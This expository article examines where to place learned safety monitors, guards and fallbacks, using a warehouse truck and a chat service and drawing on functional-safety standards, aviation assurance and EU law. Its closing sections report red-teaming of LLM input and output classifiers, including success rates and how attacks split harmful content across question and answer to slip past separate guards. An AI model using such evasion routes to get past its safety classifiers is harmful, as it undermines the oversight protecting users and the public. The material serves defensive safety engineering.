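# Where to place learned safety components in a larger AI system

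## What a learned safety component is and what its placement decides

A learned safety component is a trained model meant to prevent or limit harm within a larger system. Examples include a neural network that detects people in a camera image so that a vehicle can brake, and a classifier that screens what users type into a chatbot and blocks requests for dangerous help. Other parts of the system supply the component's input and act on its output, so whether anyone gets hurt depends on the whole chain. Designers therefore have to decide where in the system to put the component, what it will read and what it will control.

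Placement is an architectural decision, and *Thinking like a Software Architect*, a textbook chapter on building software around machine learning, describes such decisions as hard to change later without a full redesign. It also advises designers to expect to update their models constantly. A learned safety component therefore has to change often within a structure that is hard to change, and most of the difficulties with placement come from that mismatch.

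### Safety functions, monitors, guards and fallbacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose correct operation keeps people from harm. A safety function is something a system must do, or must not do, to keep a stated harm acceptably unlikely. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (IEC, 2004), a guide from the international standards body for electrical technology, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Its safety function is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second when a cleaner lifts the cover by 5 mm or more. How likely this function is to work when needed is a separate requirement, called safety integrity. It applies to the switch, circuit, motor and brake together, because a worn brake can leave the cleaner unprotected even if the switch works perfectly.

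A safety function has to address a particular harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 word for word, ties each safety function to "a specific hazardous event". "Be safe" is too general to be a safety function because no one could test it.

A learned safety component performs a safety function and gets its behaviour from training on data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, uses a similar notion. It says a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A model that only adds convenience or efficiency, such as a route planner sold to save time, does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

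Three more terms describe the parts around it. A monitor observes another part of the system and assesses whether it is behaving safely. A guard is a monitor that can also block, change or redirect what it flags as unsafe. A fallback is the behaviour, controller or model that takes over when a monitor or guard flags something as unsafe.

Published work uses these terms loosely. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) includes the corrective action in its definition of a safety monitor, which makes it a guard in the terms used here. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) divides a guardrail into monitoring and intervention components. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for language-model agents, lists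 the monitor, guardrail and fallback policy separately. The fallback starts when the guardrail can no longer satisfy its constraints or a safety signal trips. Whatever the labels, the distinction between monitor and guard is worth keeping because an operator can switch off a monitor that only writes to a log without changing how the system behaves, while switching off a guard can change it.

### A warehouse vehicle and a chat service

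For example, a driverless truck may carry pallets along aisles where people also walk. Its safety function is to avoid hitting them. A learned person detector reads the camera images. The detector is a monitor if it only records what it finds, and a guard if it is connected to the brake.

The usual fallback is to stand still. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that stops for obstacles instead of steering around them. After an emergency stop, it stays put until an operator tells it to resume. But stopping reduces efficiency. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes warehouse robots that slow down, halt or make wide detours whenever a person enters their path. To address this, it proposes estimating from camera images whether the person has noticed the robot.

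Even a rule like "must not hit people" needs a defined scope. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) quotes a clause from the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, that requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts or load touch a stationary person. The clause expressly excludes someone who steps into the truck's path, so it is narrower than most people on the warehouse floor would probably assume.

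The other example is a public chat service that uses a large language model. Its safety function is to avoid helping anyone build weapons. A classifier scores the conversation for danger. The classifier is a monitor if a high score only alerts a human reviewer, and a guard if a high score stops the answer. The fallback might be a refusal or an answer from a more restricted model.

The fallbacks in the two examples differ in how long they last. A truck stopped on a level floor stays safe, but a refusal deals with only one request, and the user can rephrase it a minute later. A fallback doesn't have to do everything the original did, as the NASA-hosted talk *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out, but someone has to know that it is safe. Control engineers address this with the Simplex architecture, a well-developed design in which a monitor switches control from an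 unverified controller to a simpler, verified one before safety is lost. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that systems built on large general-purpose models typically lack both verified fallbacks and formal conditions for switching to them.

### What placement settles

The placement of a learned safety component determines what information it receives, what it can still prevent, what happens when it is wrong, and what else must change when it is changed.

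Placement first decides what information a component receives. Ferreira and colleagues sort external monitors by whether they read a model's input, its internal representation or its output. In the chat service, a guard on the input gets the user's question but not the answer, while a guard on the output gets the recipe itself, however innocently the user asked for it. In the truck, a laser gives the distance to any object but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues use a similar example, an emergency brake in a car, to explain why anyone accepts a learned component. A brake that stops for every object is too conservative to be usable, and telling people from other things requires camera pixels, which simple rules cannot interpret.

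What the component can still prevent is mostly a matter of time. Suppose the truck travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* between capturing an image and applying the brake, and then slows at a rate *a*. It needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with half a second of delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that comes to 1 metre plus 1 metre. A detector that first recognises a person at 1.5 metres gives a correct answer and the truck hits them anyway. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) states the general condition: a safety mechanism can act only while its signal is available and the affected action is still reversible. A chat guard that checks an answer before the user receives it meets that condition. A guard that reads yesterday's logs can at best get an account closed.

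The harm a component's mistake can cause depends on the system's other safeguards. If the truck also has a contact bumper that cuts the motor, a person the detector misses may end up with only a bruise. Without the bumper, nothing else would prevent a worse injury. The detector can also fail by crashing and giving no answer, so a designer has to decide whether the truck then stops or drives on. *Thinking like a Software Architect* gives the example of an autonomous train, where mistakes can be fatal and much of the safety logic is in components that don't use machine learning.

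Placement also affects coupling, the degree to which a change in one component forces changes or new tests in another. A chat guard that reads the language model's internal activations usually has to be retrained when that model is replaced. A guard that reads plain text can stay in place, but it needs new tests because the new model may phrase things differently. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues for a separate safety layer largely because engineers can then update it independently. However, *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* notes that if a design has a mathematical guarantee, replacing the model preserves that guarantee only if the proof allows for arbitrary predictions or the new model meets all of the proof's assumptions.

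*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, organises a design around decisions rather than locations: which safety decision the system makes, when that decision becomes actionable, and which part is responsible for it. This addresses a real problem with diagrams that stack defensive layers without showing which one makes the final decision. But each decision still needs information that exists only at certain points in the system, and can take effect only at certain points, so designers still have to consider placement.

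### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

A guard can let through something unsafe or flag something safe. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Here are invented counts for a chat guard that has screened 10,000 requests:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
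| Safe requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even with that low false-alarm rate, more than half of the 189 requests the guard flagged were harmless. If the same 100 unsafe requests arrived among a million and both rates stayed the same, the guard would still catch 90, but it would also flag 9,999 safe requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The share of flags that are correct therefore depends on how common unsafe requests are, as well as on the two rates.

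The rates also depend on whether a case is a single image or a whole encounter with a person. The encounter is what matters to the worker, and the truck's camera captures many images during each one. A detector that misses someone in one image out of ten may well catch them in the next, with room to brake. Another detector may miss one crouching worker in every image but never miss anyone else. The two detectors could have the same miss rate per image and very different miss rates per encounter.

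A designer can often lower the miss rate by making the guard more cautious, but this causes more false alarms. *A Digital Twin Approach for Adaptive Compliance in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a warehouse robot with a detection distance so large that it complies with the safety rule but may slow down for people who are too far away to matter.

### How a trained component differs from written rules

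Many safety functions follow written rules. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes an earlier design that surrounds each robot with green, yellow and red zones that govern its behavior. The paper's own system replaces the explicit zones with a learned control barrier, a trained function that produces safe motion commands. Anyone who has the zone rules can work out in advance what the robot should do when a person stands in the red zone, but they would have to run the trained function to find out what it does.

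A learned safety component is opaque, meaning that nobody can read its behaviour from its parameters. In ordinary software, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, an engineer can trace back through the code to find out how and why it reached a decision. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify. There is usually no detailed specification to check them against either, because the training data have taken its place. Tools that highlight which internal parts contributed to a decision help, but the same text warns that an explanation drawn from a network's middle layers cannot justify a claim of safety by itself, since unexplained processing elsewhere may invalidate it. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing. The component's own confidence is a poor substitute because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, neural networks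 can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

Drift is any change after deployment, whether in the inputs, the guarded system, the users or the policy, that makes earlier test results unreliable. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used when people wear winter clothes. Drift can happen even when the images stay the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a model that judges how close an operator may safely stand to a machine. If the machine later runs faster, the old distances are wrong, although neither the sensor nor the model has changed. Similarly, if the truck's speed rises to 3 metres per second, it needs 3.75 metres to stop, so a detector that reliably finds people at 3 metres is no longer good enough. In the chat service, users may invent new code words, or the company may change its policy on what counts as weapons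 help. Written rules also go out of date, but if a rule contains a fixed distance of 2 metres, an engineer can find that number and correct it.

Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design the measure against each risk so that it doesn't interfere with the others, and can then test it separately. The Bureau of Indian Standards text explains that this fails for trained models because data added to deal with one risk also affect the measures against other risks. New examples of coded questions about nerve agents could make the chat guard flag pharmacists, or make it worse at recognising questions about explosives. Other parts of the system may also depend on the old version's behaviour in ways nobody recorded. Checking each new version can mean rejecting some good ones. *Evolving Skill Modules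 under a Fixed Planner* (2026), which deals with long-lived robots, admits new versions of a learned skill based on statistical results from trial runs kept out of training, and at its chosen threshold the check rejects one sound candidate in five.

### Three senses of reversibility

Designers will get some of these choices wrong, so reversibility matters. Reversibility is how quickly, cheaply and safely people can undo a design choice and restore the earlier level of protection. In practice, it covers restoring the old software, restoring the old protection, and undoing harm already done, and a plan that achieves one of these may not achieve the others.

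Restoring the old software is easiest when engineers have kept the previous version and, as *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* recommends, separated updating the model from running it, so that they can validate a new version in stages and roll it back. A chat company with central servers might do this in minutes. It takes longer with vehicles. *Thinking like a Software Architect* predicts that updates to autonomous trains will reach different customers' fleets slowly and unevenly, and rollbacks presumably would too. The operator also has to know when a vehicle can safely take an update, and notice if the update fails.

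Restoring the old level of protection is harder, because the rest of the system may have changed since the old component was replaced. If the warehouse installed a better detector and then raised the truck's speed from 2 to 3 metres per second, putting the old detector back without lowering the speed would leave workers less safe than before the upgrade, even though the software is identical to what passed its tests. The chat company has the same problem if it has since replaced the language model, or if users have learned how to get past the old guard.

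The harm in both examples is mostly impossible to undo. Rolling back the software doesn't heal a crushed foot, and a user who has copied a set of instructions still has them. False alarms are usually easier to repair, because the truck can start again and the company can apologise to the pharmacist and answer the question. If a company installs a faulty chat guard and restores the old one an hour later, it may also restore the protection, but it can't take back the answers users received during that hour.

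## Deciding how much of a safety function a learned component may carry

Reverting to an earlier software version doesn't undo injuries that a failure has already caused, so before placing a learned component, designers should ask how much of the safety function has to depend on it. The answer is often less than the first design assumed.

### Measures to try before a learned component

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then to limit it through design, and only then add protective layers that must detect a danger and react to it. A wall between trucks and people works without sensing anything, while a person detector has to find each person early enough, every time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, reflects this order by defining a safety function as one that serves a measure meant to eliminate a risk or, where that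 is impossible, to reduce it.

The warehouse operator could remove or limit the hazard without a learned component. Fencing off the aisles, or running the trucks only when the building is empty, would remove it. If people and trucks have to share the aisles, a speed cap would limit it. With the delay and braking figures used earlier, a truck at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, but at 1 metre per second it needs only 0.75. A detector that first recognises someone at 1.5 metres would therefore be too late at the higher speed but in time at the lower one.

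A laser scanner that stops a truck for any object in its path also stops it for a loose strip of wrapping film, which makes adding a learned detector attractive. How the designer connects the two determines how much safety depends on the detector. If the detector can only add stops, the scanner still protects a person the detector misses. If the detector can cancel the scanner's stop after classifying an object as film, a person it misclassifies gets hit. The detector then carries the whole safety function, although diagrams of the two designs might look almost the same.

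Learned components can also weaken a built-in safety limit. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* discusses a proposal for self-driving cars in which software relies on a learned estimate, such as the grip of the road, and substitutes a worst-case value when the estimate is too uncertain. One version tolerates more uncertainty when the situation looks less risky. The paper objects that airworthiness rules require margins for conditions nobody foresaw, and that small reductions in those margins can accumulate until a system is operating well outside the risk level regulators approved. Judging the risk also requires reliable perception, which the designer already lacked.

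The order is harder to apply to the chat service because the hazard is information the language model has learned. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, restrict who may use the service, and then add classifiers. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 lists measures of all these kinds that providers might use to stop AI systems from generating intimate images of people without their consent, including data cleaning, refusal training, usage restrictions, content filters and abuse detection. A usage restriction can be an ordinary rule about accounts, but data cleaning requires someone, or some classifier, to decide which of millions of documents are dangerous.

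### Four ways to combine a function and a monitor

If a hazard remains that only a learned component can recognise, the designer has to decide whether that component does the main job, checks another component's work, or both. The safety argument depends on safety credit, the reduction in risk that a designer may count towards the target. A component can be useful and still receive no credit. In the table, "conventional" means that engineers specified the behaviour themselves and can verify it by established methods.

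| Main function | Monitor | Where the safety credit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Conventional | Both parts, under established rules, if they fail independently |
| Conventional | Learned | The main function, which has to meet the target alone |
| Learned | Conventional | Mostly the monitor and the fallback |
| Learned | Learned | Whatever testing or proof can establish for the particular pair |

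A learned monitor added to a conventional safety function is the easiest arrangement with a learned part to justify and to undo. Suppose the truck's scanner and brake already meet the target, and the warehouse adds a camera network to detect people about to step out from behind the racks. The designer claims no credit for the camera, so a person it misses is no worse off than before. If the network drifts, the operator can switch it off without reopening the safety argument, as long as nobody has raised the truck's speed since the network was added. The designer still has to check that unnecessary stops don't cause accidents.

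When the main job needs learning, a conventional monitor is easier to defend than a learned one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use a learned sensor with conventional guards and recovery actions. They keep machine learning out of the guards because the guards need more assurance than the sensor does, and learning could make their behaviour impossible to verify.

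How well a conventional guard works depends on what it has to detect. Bloomfield and colleagues describe guards for the environment, for the health of the model and for the system's behaviour. A photocell can detect that it is too dark to fly a drone. Subtler changes in the environment call for a measure of the model's confidence, and one comparison found more than 50 such measures for the single task of judging depth from stereo images. A behaviour guard works when engineers can write down a permitted range, such as a top speed, but it becomes impractical when acceptable behaviour depends on circumstances that nobody can list.

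One of the confidence measures shows why credit is hard to earn once a guard depends on learning. A network can learn to produce a confidence value *c* along with its prediction *P*. During training, the algorithm scores a blend of the prediction and the true answer *T*:

*cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

During training, a low confidence score *c* moves the network's prediction towards the correct answer, which reduces the loss when the network is likely to be wrong. A penalty on low *c* keeps the network from producing low scores all the time. In use, a low *c* can warn that the system has left familiar conditions. But *c* isn't a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever the model changes.

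The truck can use the rule "something is closer than 2 metres", but no comparable rule separates dangerous chemistry advice from harmless advice. A chat service therefore tends to end up with a learned monitor on a learned function, the arrangement for which credit is hardest to claim. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* points out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, and that the logic for deciding when to intervene can be as hard to assure as the function it protects. The paper allows one exception. If engineers can specify the decision logic precisely, they may be able to prove that a learned implementation follows it.

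Another option is to use three or more learned components with different inputs, or with different models, training data and development teams, as Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) suggest in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*. They believe that if the components fail independently, simultaneous wrong outputs could count as a fault that needs no further measures under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. But each component may still have to meet the original requirements against design errors.

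### How aviation divides the burden

Civil aviation has explicit rules for sharing requirements between parts. Engineers give each function a development assurance level, from A for the most critical to E for the least, which determines how rigorous its development must be. This level is separate from the permitted failure rate per hour of operation. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* applies aviation's traditional design patterns to learned functions.

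In the simplest pattern, the learned function works alone and inherits every requirement. The paper considers this acceptable only when the safety requirements are minimal, because there is no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate. It mentions a 2020 report that claimed to have done so for a safety-critical aviation application, but the details of the method were withheld from the public.

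An active monitor checks the main function and, if it finds a fault, disconnects the function's output or marks it as invalid. Adding one changes the allocation, typically to level A for the monitor and level C for the more complex function. This makes sense only if the system can tolerate losing the function. The warehouse truck can, because it can stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight may not be able to.

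A parallel backup deals with that problem by taking over when the main function fails. In conventional designs, the main function could have level A and the backup level C. For a learned main function, the paper suggests reversing these levels, so that the backup has level A. However, the main function must detect its own failure and hand over control, and the paper finds little evidence that learned functions can do this reliably. Engineers therefore combine the two patterns by having a monitor switch to the backup, as in the Simplex architecture.

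The lower level for the learned function comes with conditions. If the monitor, switch and backup need level A, current aviation processes require all of the following:

- The learned function reaches at least level C, and the designer has taken no credit for the same reduction at a higher level of the design.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function under all operating conditions.
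- No failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

Isolating the parts from each other may satisfy the last condition, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can meet the other two. Even level C is an obstacle, because engineers haven't agreed how to demonstrate any assurance level for a learned function.

Using two channels doesn't automatically justify lower safety requirements for each. The paper describes a collision-avoidance design for drones in which neural networks handle the inputs where they perform well and a lookup table handles the rest. Only one channel produces the output at a time, so nothing catches its mistakes, and both the networks and the table must meet the full requirements. The networks save memory and power, but the table would still have to be able to handle every input.

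### How often the monitor may miss

Suppose a learned function fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the target for the whole system is once in 10 million hours. In IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, that target lies on the boundary between the second and third of four safety integrity levels for functions in continuous use. If harm happens only when the learned function fails and the monitor misses the failure, the monitor's permitted miss rate *m* is

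*m* = 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

or 1 failure in 10,000. To demonstrate this, engineers can present the monitor with *n* independent failures and see whether it misses any. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of catching them all would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* ≥ 29,956, or about 30,000 trials without a miss. If the monitor misses once, the engineers need about 47,400 trials in total, provided they planned for that in advance.

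A monitor that misses exactly 1 failure in 10,000 would miss three on average during the test, and would pass only one time in twenty. For an even chance of passing, a monitor needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 43,000.

Each trial also has to be a dangerous failure of the learned function, and the truck produces one of those every 1,000 hours. Collecting 30,000 would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years with one truck running continuously. Demonstrating the 1-in-10-million target directly would take about the same number of accident-free hours. Splitting the target between a function and a monitor therefore saves no testing time unless engineers can produce failures on purpose, for example with staged scenes, simulation or artificially corrupted outputs. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely those failures resemble real ones.

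The calculation depends on several other assumptions:

- The learned function really does fail no more than once in 1,000 hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Confidence that both estimates hold at once could then be as low as 90%.
- The trials are independent and occur in the same proportions as failures in real use. Thirty thousand video frames from ten encounters don't count as 30,000 trials.
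- The monitor always runs, and the fallback always works in time. A brake that fails once in 10,000 activations would use up the monitor's entire allowance.
- Neither component changes after the test.

The miss rate in the formula applies to cases where the learned function has already failed, and these may be the hardest cases for the monitor too. Suppose one failure in a hundred involves a crouching worker whom the monitor always misses. The combined failure rate is then at least one per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the target. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) advises designers not to assume independence and to base their estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible.

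The learned function's quality matters even when the monitor is credited with most of the risk reduction. If the function fails once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the monitor must miss no more than 1 failure in 100,000, and the test of the monitor grows to about 300,000 trials.

### Objections to relying on a guard

Good test results are not enough to show that a guard deserves its credit. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues list "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim in a safety argument, collected in workshops with outside experts. Some are common software problems. The guard may contain programming errors, perhaps inherited from a library, or its checks may take too long. For slow guards, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest simplifying the guard and raising an alert when it has trouble keeping up.

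Other defeaters concern the guard's effect on the wider system. A guard that is too sensitive can make that system less safe, for example if a truck brakes so often that its load shifts or another truck runs into it. In aviation, swerving to avoid an obstacle that isn't there may also be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend analysing the trade-off between misses and false alarms for the whole system, since someone looking only at the guard could easily conclude that more sensitivity is always better.

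A guard may also fail to detect that the system has left the conditions it was designed for. The suggested remedies are well-defined operating requirements, testing and restrictions on use. These help with conditions that someone has anticipated, but much less with an input that looks ordinary but leads the learned function to a wrong answer. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* explains that monitors for such inputs are hard to specify because the inputs are, by definition, unexpected. This is probably the most serious objection, because aviation's conditions for credit require the monitor to catch every failure.

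Even a mathematical proof may cover only some failures. The same aviation paper describes a method that enlarges the boxes a neural network draws around objects in an image. Its inventors proved that the enlarged boxes will contain the whole object as long as the network's boxes overlap the real objects at least as well as they did in training. But if the network doesn't detect a person, there is no box to enlarge. A designer could count the method as protection against badly placed boxes, but would need another safeguard for people the network misses.

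Guards are attractive partly because they should cost much less to develop and verify than the function they check. According to the paper, this is doubtful for learned functions, since the monitor may also need to be complex. Some researchers also argue that the monitor should use the same sensor inputs as the main system, because the main system will always have better perception. This would give the monitor better information but also expose it to the same sensor faults.

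### What functional-safety standards allow

Functional-safety standards were developed for systems whose behaviour engineers can specify, trace through the design and test piece by piece. Morikawa and Matsubara compared these expectations with machine learning in 2020. Besides the opacity and missing specifications described earlier, they found that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. Tools that explain a model's outputs met some of the expectations, but only partially. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults, and Morikawa and Matsubara concluded that learned components couldn't meet the existing standards directly.

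They proposed five ways to close the gap: an external safety monitor, redundant learned components, an assessed development process, a measured rate of dangerous failures, and a record of successful use. The monitor reduces the requirements on the learned component the most. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can treat the learned component as not safety-related and develop it under ordinary quality management, while the monitor must meet the integrity level that the learned component would have needed. To establish independence, engineers have to analyse whether a common cause could disable both parts and whether a failure in one could spread to the other.

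Aviation is stricter, since it still requires the learned function to meet at least level C. The calculation above supports this approach, because calling a function "not safety-related" doesn't change how often it fails, and that rate determines how good the monitor has to be.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with AI more directly. It distinguishes systems in which AI takes part in the safety function, systems in which AI can affect that function only indirectly, and systems in which engineers have isolated the AI so that it has no effect on the function. It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, while for Class III they can't identify methods that would be sufficient. A deep network that recognises people is unlikely to belong in Class I. The report offers guidance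 but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since begun work on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

### How EU law classifies the component

Unlike these standards, EU law determines which products need an outside assessment before sale and what duties their makers have. It uses two different definitions of "safety component".

Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component is a physical or digital part, including software, that performs a safety function and is "independently placed on the market". The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A person detector that a camera company sells to truck manufacturers can fit this definition. The same detector doesn't fit if a truck manufacturer develops it for its own trucks, because nobody sells it separately.

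Both versions can still need an outside assessment. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that a notified body, an organisation approved by a national authority, must assess even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. One entry covers safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. Another covers machinery with such a system built in, though the notified body must assess only the learned system. The camera company would need the assessment for a detector it sells separately, and the truck manufacturer for one it builds in. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a detector whose parameters the manufacturer freezes before sale.

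The European Commission can move a category out of Part A, and one ground for including a category is a lack of suitable harmonised standards. Better standards for learned safety functions could therefore weaken the case for compulsory outside assessment.

The AI Act's definition of a safety component applies whether or not the part is sold separately. As amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it covers any part of a product or AI system that either performs a safety function there or would put people's health and safety, or property, in danger if it failed or worked incorrectly. For the first alternative, the amendment adds the test that the part's "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. The earlier wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, had the same two alternatives but didn't explain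 what a safety function was.

The definition excludes tools that serve only convenience or efficiency, but a provider can't avoid it just by describing a product differently, because it still covers any system whose failure would be dangerous. A program that schedules battery charging for the trucks would normally be excluded, but not if it could cut power to the brakes by mistake.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the adopted text of the amendment, also changes how the AI Act applies to machinery. Because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, lawmakers moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until there are AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they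 comply.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended definition and the new treatment of machinery enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation begins to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products under the AI Act's Annex I; the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

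For products such as lifts, which remain directly under the AI Act, a learned safety component doesn't by itself mean the manufacturer must use an outside assessor. Whether one is needed depends on the law for the particular product. The warehouse truck's detector needs one because the Machinery Regulation lists it.

The chat guard's purpose is to prevent harm to people, so it may well count as a safety component of an AI system, but that alone doesn't trigger the high-risk duties. The system would also have to belong to a product that needs outside assessment under one of the listed product laws, or have a use listed in Annex III, such as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity. A guard on a general chat service would normally meet neither condition, so its maker could install, change or remove it without taking on those duties.

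## Choosing where a guard looks and where it can intervene

The maker of a general chat service is mostly free to decide where its guard goes. The choice is a trade-off because a guard placed later in the system has more evidence of harm but less chance to prevent it.

### Following one request through the system

Suppose a laboratory technician asks a chat service how to clean stained glassware and tells it to order the supplies. The service passes the text to a language model, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. The model then writes an answer one token at a time, and the technician watches it appear. This service is also an agent, meaning the model can act through other software. To order the supplies, the model prepares a tool call, an instruction to that software, which will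 send the order to a chemical supplier. Afterwards, the service keeps a log of the whole episode. Designers can put a check at any of six positions along the way.

| Position | What the check can read | What it can still prevent | Delay and cost | Coupling to the guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and any earlier conversation | The whole answer and every action | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds before the answer starts | Low: works with any model, but needs new tests when the model changes |
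| Activations | The model's internal numbers for the question and the answer so far | Whatever the model hasn't yet written | Almost no extra computation | Very high: fits one version of one model |
| Output as it streams | The answer so far, without the question | The rest of the answer, but not text the user already has | A score at every token | Low to moderate: depends on how the model phrases things |
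| Whole exchange | The question and the answer so far | The whole answer, if the question is enough to go on; otherwise the rest of it | The most expensive way to read text, unless a cheaper check comes first | Low to moderate, as for output |
| Tool call before it runs | The proposed action and whatever context the designer supplies | The action itself | A pause before each action it checks | Moderate: depends on the tools and permissions as well as the model |
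| Log afterwards | Everything the service recorded, including results | Repetition, and harm that hasn't spread yet | No wait for the user, so it can be slow and thorough | Low: depends mainly on what the log contains |

An input guard can stop a request before the language model processes it. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) presents one for questions about Chinese law and compliance that takes about 22 milliseconds on a specialised chip. Chen estimates that guards that generate their verdict as text, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds. A guard that reads the language model's activations can't stop a request this early, because there are no activations until the model has read the question. It also can't protect a model hosted by another company unless that company gives access to the model's internals.

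A guard that reads only the question can block one that sounds dangerous but has a harmless answer. Before Chen trained the model for this task, it flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions, many of them about whether some act was a crime. After training, it flagged one. But training doesn't solve a related problem, which Li and Zhan (2026) attribute in *Safe Responses Matter* to the guard's position. An input guard blocks a harmful request even if the model would have refused it or replied with sensible advice. Their own guard reads activations to predict whether the answer will be unsafe, so it doesn't have to decide whether the request was dangerous. In its training data, a refusal or a warning counts as safe however harmful the request was.

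### Separate guards for the question and the answer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried several of these positions and published the results. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with two guards, one checking what users type and the other checking what the model writes. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. For instance, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

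The output classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still generating it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier learns from finished answers, each with a single label. Training compares its estimate after every token with the label for the whole answer. The classifier can therefore react to where an answer seems to be heading, before anything plainly forbidden appears.

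Sharma and colleagues measured what each guard contributed by reusing a sample of prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to get past a system's safeguards to help its developer find weaknesses. About 14% of the attempts succeeded against a model that had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The second drop is smaller partly because few successful attempts were left for the output classifier to catch, so the figures don't show that it was the weaker of the two.

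The red-teamers had attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial service. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

One attack on the prototype looked like a complete success, but the team found that a programming error was at fault, not either classifier. The output classifier had flagged the answer correctly and in time, but the error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Testing a classifier separately from the service would not reveal this kind of fault.

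### One guard for the whole exchange

Further red-teaming showed that people could still get harmful material past both classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the weakness to the separation between the two. The meaning of an answer can depend on the question, so text that looks harmless on its own may give the person who asked for it harmful information. It can also be hard to tell what a question is really seeking until the model begins to answer. A guard that reads only the question or only the answer lacks the evidence that comes from reading them together.

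These attacks got past the guards but also made the model's answers worse. A Claude model's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues didn't find this very reassuring, because the size of the drop varied so much that someone could probably find an attack that caused a smaller one.

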